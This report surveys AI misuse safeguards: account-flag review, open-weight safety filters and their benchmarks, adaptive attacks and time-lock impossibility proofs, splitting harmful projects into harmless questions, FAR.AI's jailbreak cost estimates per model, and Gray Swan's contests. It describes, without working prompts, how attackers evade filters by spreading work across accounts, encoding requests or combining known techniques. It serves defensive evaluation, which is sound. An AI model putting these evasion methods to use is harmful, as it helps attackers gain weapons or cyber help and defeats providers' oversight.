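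Several flags on an account are much stronger evidence of an attack than one. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random, and a million ordinary users send 100 requests each. About 49,000 of them would get at least one flag, but only about 20 would get three or more. An attacker blocked once every four messages, the average on Gray Swan's platform, would get about 25 flags in 100 messages. A rule that sends accounts with three flags to a reviewer would therefore catch this attacker and very few ordinary users.

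In practice, flags are not spread randomly across users, since a virologist or security researcher may set off the filter every day for legitimate reasons. Such people would make up much of the reviewer's list. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI sends accounts that exceed a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to human review, and it can then choose a milder measure than a ban.

Attackers can also spread their work across several accounts. If the attacker in the example used 25 accounts, each would have about one flag, like tens of thousands of innocent accounts. The developer would then have to link the accounts, for instance by noticing that they were sending variations of the same text. Business customers' shared accounts create a similar problem. For customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work, OpenAI either arranges to keep the content its classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that it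 can investigate, or exchanges threat information with them.

AISI took six hours to develop its jailbreak of GPT-5.5. If an attacker did the same work in one sitting, a team that reviewed flagged accounts once a day might not notice the attempts until one had succeeded. The team could still close the account and use the recorded attempts to repair the filter, but the attacker might already have used the jailbreak or shared it.

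## Open-weight filters on fixed tests and against adaptive attackers

Outsiders can test Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters only through the companies' products or with special access like AISI's. Other filters are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. Businesses use these filters to protect their own models, and researchers can test the filters as often as they like and publish the details. Attackers can also practise on a downloaded copy without a provider flagging their failed attempts.

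### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023. It is a language model that reads a request, alone or with its answer, and writes "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories of harm it found. Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Allen AI's WildGuard follow the same design, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Most of these filters have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion and also reads images.

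The table gives figures from *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety tests for reasoning models.

| Filter | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Accepts the user's own categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 | No |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2 or 9 billion | 10,500 | No |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 86,759 | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Not given | No |
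| Nemotron Safety Guard | 2025 | 8 billion | 514,617 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion | Not given | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.8 million | Yes |

The last column is a simplification. Llama Guard reads its list of categories along with each request, so a user can edit the list. But Meta trained the filter on examples sorted into Meta's own categories (six in the first version). A company that wants to forbid something outside those categories may have to collect examples and retrain the filter.

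OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that the user writes and can rewrite to change what the filter blocks. It reasons about the policy and the text before choosing a label, much like the second stage of OpenAI's biology monitors. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, also reads a policy in plain language, but has only 3 billion parameters and returns a score. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) reports that the model performs as well on text as filters up to seven times its size.

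OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that, despite this flexibility, gpt-oss-safeguard can do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples. The model is also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own internal version reads. In one test, OpenAI gave the filters several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion parameters, got 46.3% of the texts right, compared with 52.2% for the internal version and 32.5% for the ordinary model from which OpenAI had built gpt-oss-safeguard. These scores understate how accurate the filters are on a single policy. For example, a filter that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent.

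### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually score a filter on a fixed set of prompts that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. They report recall and precision, and often combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open filters on 79,331 prompts. The table shows six of the filters. The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision and the share of prompts labelled unsafe, which was 54.7%.

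| Filter | Recall | Precision | F1 | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4 billion parameters) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (8 billion) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 31% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 73.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 58.6% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 7% |

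Harsh and colleagues rank the filters by recall because they consider a missed harmful prompt worse than a false alarm. Alibaba's Qwen Guard is the best of the 14 by that measure, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe prompts. Its precision looks respectable only because more than half of the test prompts were unsafe, a far higher share than any ordinary service receives. The safe prompts were probably also harder to classify than everyday traffic, since they all came from a collection of text assembled for research on toxic language.

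That collection also supplied 73% of the unsafe prompts. Harsh and colleagues labelled its texts using an automatic toxicity score and counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe, so a filter that allows swearing scores much lower. They also removed prompts about weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, which they classed as security rather than safety. The low recall of gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 therefore mostly reflects missed insults, profanity and threats, and is almost no evidence of how well they catch requests for help with weapons.

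Small scoring choices can change the ranking substantially. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have fallen to 46.8% and its rank from first to tenth. The choice of policy also matters for filters that read one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard using the standards that its researchers had used to label their own training data, and the filter averaged 81.8 out of 100 over seven tests. The tests were different, so the policy may explain only part of the gap between this score and gpt-oss-safeguard's 38.0% F1.

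Another common method is to send a stored set of jailbreaks through the filter and the model together and measure the attack success rate. The result also depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), a small study of unfiltered models, first used a judge that searched for standard refusal phrases. This judge put the attack success rate at 40.8% for Llama 3.1 and 16.8% for Llama 3. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The first judge matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly ones.

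Even an accurate judge does not show whether the filter or the model stopped an attack. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the filter's fixed refusal message separately from the model's own refusals. They put WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. When the requests were sent as encoded text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard reads only text and blocked none of the requests sent as images, so every refusal came from the model. A filter that could read images blocked 99 out of 100 requests in each format.

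WildGuard's share of the refusals rose to 99% when the researchers gave it the original request instead of the encoded one. No deployed filter would have the original, but Zhang and colleagues found that the code of several published tests can pass it to the filter without the tester noticing. A filter's share of refusals can also exaggerate its usefulness because, as Karne found, the model might have refused the same requests anyway.

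### Why the scores age

A public test set becomes less informative once developers train on it. They may do this deliberately, to fix known weaknesses, or accidentally, because their training data comes from the same public sources. Other teams, for example, have trained filters on the labelled prompts released with WildGuard. Meanwhile, attackers move on to methods that the old set does not contain.

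*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on published prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of one version of Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the published prompts. However, many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or academic work, which could make it harder to recognise even for a filter trained on neither set. A tester would need new prompts as difficult as the published ones to separate the two explanations.

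Young also found that two of the filters, Nemotron and a version of Granite Guardian, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. These filters are language models, so an attacker can try to jailbreak them too.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme example. A detector from the security company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, flagging none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But JailbreakBench contains plainly worded requests, and the detector looks for the wording of attacks, so it may have been unsuited to that test.

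Developers can look for overlap by comparing the wording of training and test prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), researchers broke each prompt into all its sequences of three words. If A and B are the sets of sequences from two prompts, their resemblance is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of sequences they share divided by the number in either. The researchers counted a resemblance of at least 0.5 as a near-duplicate and found eight pairs divided between parts of the data that should have been separate. They did not rerun their tests without these pairs. This kind of check finds copied text but can miss an old jailbreak in new words. Outsiders also need the training data to run it, and the newest Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard learned from their developers' private data.

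### FAR.AI's pipeline

A 2025 experiment by FAR.AI, which later tested OpenAI's safeguards, shows how much results on a fixed set of attacks can differ from results against an adaptive attacker. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) placed an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. They compared several open filters in these two positions, along with one they made by giving the language model Gemma 2 instructions and a few labelled examples. Google had built one of the open filters, ShieldGemma, by fine-tuning the same version of Gemma 2, so comparing it with the team's filter meant comparing specialised training with prompting.

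To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted every pipeline's thresholds so that it refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. This gave the defence a large advantage, and they describe the rate as impractically high for most uses. Anthropic's 2026 filters refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

They then ran three existing attack methods on two sets of forbidden requests. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests on subjects such as violence, illegal goods and disinformation. ClearHarm contains requests that have no legitimate use and whose answers could cause severe harm. Each attack could make many attempts at a request, and it succeeded if the judge gave at least one answer the highest score for harmfulness.

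ShieldGemma was the best of the existing filters against the strongest of the three attacks, which rewords requests persuasively. The prompted Gemma 2 did better, reducing the attack's success rate on ClearHarm to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues think the attack works best on subjects with legitimate uses, where a harmful request can look innocent. ClearHarm's requests are hard to disguise this way. But most of the other pipelines did worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, so its requests were not easy for every filter to recognise.

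Training a filter may still be useful, even though the prompted filter did well. ShieldGemma was trained on about 10,000 examples covering only four categories of harm, and perhaps none of those categories matched ClearHarm well. Anthropic tried both prompting and fine-tuning for its own input classifier and preferred fine-tuning.

McKenzie and colleagues' attack on the pipeline itself succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, or 33% when they developed it without access to the target.

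The higher figure depends on attackers being able to tell which part of the pipeline blocked them. A provider could hide this and close accounts that set off many flags, but neither measure would do much against an attack developed on someone else's filter, as in the 33% result. McKenzie and colleagues also left out exchange classifiers, which read the request and answer together, because a request that gets past the input classifier might get past them too. Results from Anthropic's bounty later suggested that reading both together helps more than it hurts.

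### Retesting published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Adaptive attacks got past all 12. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including three of the four filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth filter.

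Those four filters are only loosely comparable to the ones that guard Claude or ChatGPT. Three were small classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the fourth was Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public. The tests covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack another person's AI agent. The harmful text can look like an ordinary office message, which makes it harder to distinguish from normal traffic than a recipe for a nerve agent. A filter that blocked every such message would also block a lot of real correspondence.

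The automated attack also received the filters' confidence scores, as AISI did when it tested Anthropic's classifiers. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker this help to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take, so their results can't be compared with AISI's attack times. The results do show that the original tests were too weak to support the claims made for these defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should try their hardest to break it, and that even a failed attempt does not prove it secure. They still recommend filters as a useful but limited layer, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

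### What no filter can do

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that certain kinds of filter must fail. It considers a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards. Filters normally do, since one as large as the model would double the cost and would itself need to be trustworthy.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a fixed amount of computation, and adding computers does not make it faster. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from a large number of innocent ones.

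Let R be the share of these hidden attacks that the filter blocks and F the share of innocent prompts it blocks. If the filter cannot tell the two groups apart, then

|R − F| ≤ ε

where ε is a negligibly small number. A filter that blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts would therefore catch about 0.05% of the attacks, and it could catch them all only by blocking everything.

The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that innocent prompts are highly varied, so that the attack can hide among them. The most important limitation is that Ball and colleagues prove only that some model exists for which every fast filter fails, and they construct that model for the purpose. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in computer security have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. The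 theorem also covers only filters outside the model. It doesn't apply to a linear probe, which works inside the model, but a probe isn't guaranteed to work either.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. Here they assume that it is very hard to determine whether an answer is harmful, as it might be for a complicated business plan with a hidden effect. They say an output filter is trivial to build for answers that are easy to recognise as harmful.

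An older argument, from *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), assumes a filter that sees only the answer and a model that can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user chooses. For any permitted text x and forbidden text y, some code turns y into x. The user may know how to reverse that code, so x could be y in disguise. To block every disguised copy of a forbidden text, the filter would therefore have to block every permitted text too, so the only options are to block everything or block nothing.

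In practice, models make mistakes when they use complicated codes, as Anthropic's tests on science questions showed. The proof also fails if the filter can read the request, because the user explains the code there. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Anthropic's exchange classifier takes advantage of it.

### Splitting a project into harmless questions

Glukhov and colleagues' other argument applies to a filter that reads both the request and the answer. Many parts of a harmful project are harmless by themselves. If someone asks about each part in a separate conversation, the filter never receives the whole project at once. It could block all the parts only by also blocking many ordinary questions about chemistry, biology or programming.

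To split a project into separate requests, a user must know which parts to ask for and how to put them together. In the extreme case, a user could request any forbidden text one letter at a time, and no filter could reasonably block single letters, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. Splitting therefore helps most when the user understands the project's overall structure but lacks certain details.

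A follow-up paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measures how much an attacker learns from such questions. It uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. Let p be the probability that the attacker, here a small language model, assigns to the correct answer before questioning the protected model, and q the probability afterwards. The leakage is

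q × log(q / p)

With natural logarithms, a rise in probability from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02. The probability grows ninefold in both cases, but the attacker ends up with a usable answer only in the first. An attack success rate would count neither, because none of the individual answers breaks a rule.

When Llama Guard 3 checked requests and answers, splitting the questions leaked more information than a conventional jailbreak and triggered at most about one flag for every three attacks. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than following a procedure in a laboratory, so the test does not show that the attacker could carry out a dangerous project.

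Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a defence can guarantee a limit on leakage only by becoming less useful to honest users. One such defence withholds answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more. A vaccine researcher would lose some of the same answers as an attacker.

### Raising the cost of an attack

These proofs rule out a guarantee that a filter will stop every attack, but a developer may still be satisfied with a filter if most attackers give up or get caught. If a filter reduces the chance of success from 50% to 1% per attempt, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of two. If the provider also closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before the ban. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that nobody has published a working jailbreak.

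In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, where engineers rarely expect perfect protection and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring. OpenAI's trusted access for biologists is an example of access control.

Making attacks harder works less well when attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, because most of these never set off the filter and so there are few flags to count. The attacker's main obstacle is knowing what to ask, which hinders novices most. This obstacle may shrink as freely available models improve. In the 2024 experiment, a language model with at most about 8 billion parameters wrote the questions and combined the answers by itself.

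## FAR.AI's comparison of developers' safeguards

The cost of getting past a filter varies greatly between developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against flagship models from four companies and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. Timm and colleagues tried random combinations of known techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences matter because an attacker who fails with one model can try another.

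### The requests and the graders

The test used 72 forbidden requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and half openly stated a harmful purpose.

A jailbroken language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote most of the requests. Two outside experts then reviewed each technical question and suggested changes if it had an innocent use. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and ordinary industrial knowledge overlap. The researchers also asked the four models whether each request was harmful. In 1,439 of 1,440 cases, the model classified the request as harmful or refused to classify it.

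Three automatic graders scored every answer. They checked whether the model had complied, whether it had answered the original question, and whether the answer contained at least half of the harmful details in a rubric. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed all three checks. People labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

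These misses make the rule for a universal jailbreak, success on 75% of a domain's requests, stricter than it looks. If the graders missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests to score 75%. In biology, where they missed a third, a jailbreak that always worked would still average only 67%. The misses were probably less evenly spread, since ten jailbreaks of an older model, Grok 4.3, did reach 75% in biology. But finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed 11%.

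### From 1,500 combinations to confirmed jailbreaks

The researchers built their attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Few components work well alone, so a program assembled 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the components that usually work best.

Running every combination on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers used three rounds and judged each domain separately. A combination had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of all 72 requests in the domain. The first round discards few good combinations, because one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing. One that works on only half the requests has a 64% chance of passing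 the first round but almost no chance of passing the last.

All the attacks were ordinary messages sent through the companies' APIs, so the study did not test models working as agents. The researchers set most models to reason at length before answering, which usually makes them harder to jailbreak. In the first round, they used a lower setting for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that performed best, so the difference in settings did not favour them.

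### Large differences between developers and subjects

The table counts a jailbreak once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
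| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not adapted the combinations to either model, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Both searches did best against the same models in the same domains, which suggests that the expert was exploiting known weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

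Newer models were not always more robust. The expert's combinations produced ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, none of which worked well enough on Grok 4.5. But in every other domain, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

Filters may explain some of the differences between subjects. Timm and colleagues sent the forbidden requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the provider blocked before the model began to answer. The next table averages the results for the two kinds of request and adds the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in each subject.

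| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Claude Fable 5: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% | 100% |
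| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% | 100% |

Google and SpaceXAI blocked most biology requests but few or none on explosives or cyberattacks. Biology was also the only subject in which the random search found no universal jailbreak of their models. But blocking direct requests is not enough to stop disguised ones. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of the chemistry requests, yet Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted chemistry attacks even though its provider blocked almost no chemistry requests in advance, so the model's own refusals or a later filter must have stopped the attacks.

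FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, discussed the gap between biology and other subjects in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He said companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that a new safeguard takes about a year to prepare. Biology also has a clearer boundary between acceptable and dangerous questions. In chemistry, international treaties list the weapons agents, so the secret is how to make them, and much of that knowledge has industrial uses.

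Without a jailbreak, no model answered any of the requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, even when the researchers asked ten times, but Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once. With a jailbreak, the openly harmful requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. The interviewer found it odd that stating a harmful purpose made so little difference. Gleave suggested that developers may not bother to train against stated intent because an attacker can leave it out.

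The study did not include harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Fable 5's 100% in every domain could come from an accurate filter or from one that also blocks many harmless requests. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and on answering harmless ones.

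### Putting a price on a failed search

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and several of the 63 may be versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm a first one, which gives the costs by domain in the table above:

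cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

Here c is the average price of an attempt, and N is the number of combinations in the search. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and a share s of them do well enough to go on to a longer test of 103 requests. W is the number of combinations expected to pass both tests. D raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-duplicates.

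In a hypothetical example, an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, 50 out of 1,000 pass both tests, and D is 2. Testing a combination then costs $1.75 on average, and the attacker spends about $70 to find a universal jailbreak.

The two methods can give very different prices. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, while the table gives an estimate of $206. The $24 figure appears to be a plain average, like the $58. The statement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, although the researchers found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

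When a search finds no working combinations, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers set W to 3 instead. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such combinations work. An attacker choosing at random would then need to test at least 333 on average, which the researchers estimate would cost about $14,200.

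This figure is a lower bound on the average cost to an attacker, though Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of that amount.

The bound also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and chooses combinations at random from the same pool. An expert would probably need fewer attempts, and someone without the tools would first have to build them. The price covers only use of the model, not the attacker's time or the accounts a provider might close. Gleave thinks bans add little, because resellers make new accounts easy to get.

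The $14,200 bound is also the same wherever the search found nothing, for biology on Grok 4.5 and for every domain on Fable 5, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest. A larger search that also found nothing would have raised the bound even if the filters were the same.

The dollar amounts are most useful for ranking the models. When the researchers assumed an attacker who skipped the short test, the typical cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from $393 to $3,300, and the cost for Grok 4.5 rose from $164 to $925. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break under every assumption they tried.

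### Known techniques and new ones

The 67 building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate what share of them work. If 0.3% worked against Fable 5, FAR.AI's own pool would contain about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The sample provides much weaker evidence about techniques outside the pool. The researchers rewrote the published attacks because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording, but kept the underlying ideas. Like other public test sets, the pool will become outdated as developers train on it and attackers find new methods. A guest on CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that were developed on small open-weight models and worked unchanged on leading ones, as well as AI systems trained to attack other models.

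FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, mainly because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The omission matters most for the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours, although it had more access than an ordinary attacker. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. FAR.AI's earlier attack on a pipeline of open filters had succeeded largely because it tackled the filters one at a time.

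Someone who wants help with a single project may not need a universal jailbreak. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, testers from the US Government Accountability Office got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each of the four services in under 12 hours. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, since one plan is far less than answers to 75% of the questions in a domain. The tests also took place before the release of Fable 5.

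FAR.AI also did not test whether the jailbroken answers were correct. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work from Anthropic in which recent models lost almost no accuracy. Some of the jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini may have produced poor advice, but the Anthropic result suggests that developers should not rely on this.

### The Minimal Standard

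FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with its results. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in the pool can reliably get practical help with the five kinds of harm. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail it. Failing is more informative than passing, because it shows that a model is open to attacks other companies already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

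Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. They say providers should monitor the model's written reasoning and internal activations, and put separate filters on requests and answers. The filters should recognise common encodings and take the earlier conversation into account. They also recommend that developers train models not to let a user's instructions override the safety rules, and test combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

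Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that if he could have only one layer of defense, he would make the model reason before answering and monitor the whole transcript. A jailbroken model usually still writes down the harmful thing it is about to do. He is more cautious about probes because they depend on the same activations as the model's own refusals, so one attack might defeat both. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier made different mistakes, but that comparison did not include the model's own refusals.

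FAR.AI sent the companies an uncensored version of the report before publication so they could correct errors and fix the weaknesses. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He said Google was constantly improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

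Shah's objection is partly fair, since FAR.AI counted jailbreaks without measuring how much harm each could enable. But 231 methods that each get a model to answer most questions in a weapons domain would be a serious problem even if many of the answers were flawed. Developers also disagree about which findings are serious. Gleave says one company may treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency while another says fixing that kind of problem is not on its roadmap.

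The July results do not cover the companies' later models. The security company F5 Labs ranks Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, but its test differs from FAR.AI's, so the rank does not show that SpaceXAI fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found. FAR.AI plans to add new flagship models and a section on open-weight models. Its testers have broken each open-weight model they tried within a few hours. In a separate FAR.AI test, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% after a simple bypass.

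### Gray Swan's standing contest

Open contests can supply new attacks that a fixed pool lacks. Gray Swan, whose platform OpenAI used to test GPT-5, has run a public contest called the Arena since September 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that participants in the first competition jailbroke some open-weight Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says developers have since made their models much more robust.

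Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a competition offering $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It released new scenarios every week until 2 November. The competition was about prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack another person's AI agent, so the results provide little evidence about filters that stop users from getting help with weapons.

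An ongoing contest can measure how long new models hold out against attackers who adapt, and whether that time grows from year to year. FAR.AI's study could not measure this because its attacks did not adapt to the defences and it tested each model in a single week. The study's advantage is that every model faced the same attacks, whereas in a contest one model may attract more or better attackers because it is newer or the prize is larger.

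The number of attackers can also change. About 15,000 people joined the Arena's online community, and the most successful participant in the original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If a contest produced 40 jailbreaks from 1,000 active participants one year and 20 from 500 the next, the total would halve even though the average per participant stayed the same. Organisers therefore need to publish the number of active participants and the time they spent, as Anthropic did after its public challenge.

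Gray Swan also uses attacks from contests in the Arena to keep a fixed test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, up to date. It runs the test on new models as they appear and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because many attacks that each work occasionally would raise the rate even if none were universal.

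## Claude Fable 5's filters, their false alarms and the monitoring behind them

Claude Fable 5 blocked every undisguised harmful request in FAR.AI's comparison, but the test included no harmless requests. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, its filters also blocked almost all biology questions and much routine computer security work. Anthropic spent the following months making the filters more precise, and it also added a new way to look for misuse after the model has answered.

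### Four kinds of cyber request

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, so a filter against cyberattacks can't block every request about cybersecurity. Someone who searches a program for weaknesses may want to fix them or to break in. Anthropic therefore trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of request, which it described in detail when the model returned from its suspension.

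| Category | Everyday example | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A criminal wants ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block |
| High-risk dual use | A company hires a tester to break into its network and show where it is weak | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | An administrator lists which of a company's servers are visible from the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
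| Benign | A programmer fixes a known flaw in a website's code | Allow |

The first category also includes some legitimate work. For instance, defenders regularly use methods of getting past antivirus software to test their own systems. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because it thinks answering them would help attackers far more than defenders.

In the second category, a legitimate request and a criminal one can be worded identically. The difference is who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed, which a classifier that reads only the text can't check, even with better training. Anthropic expects to block such work until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

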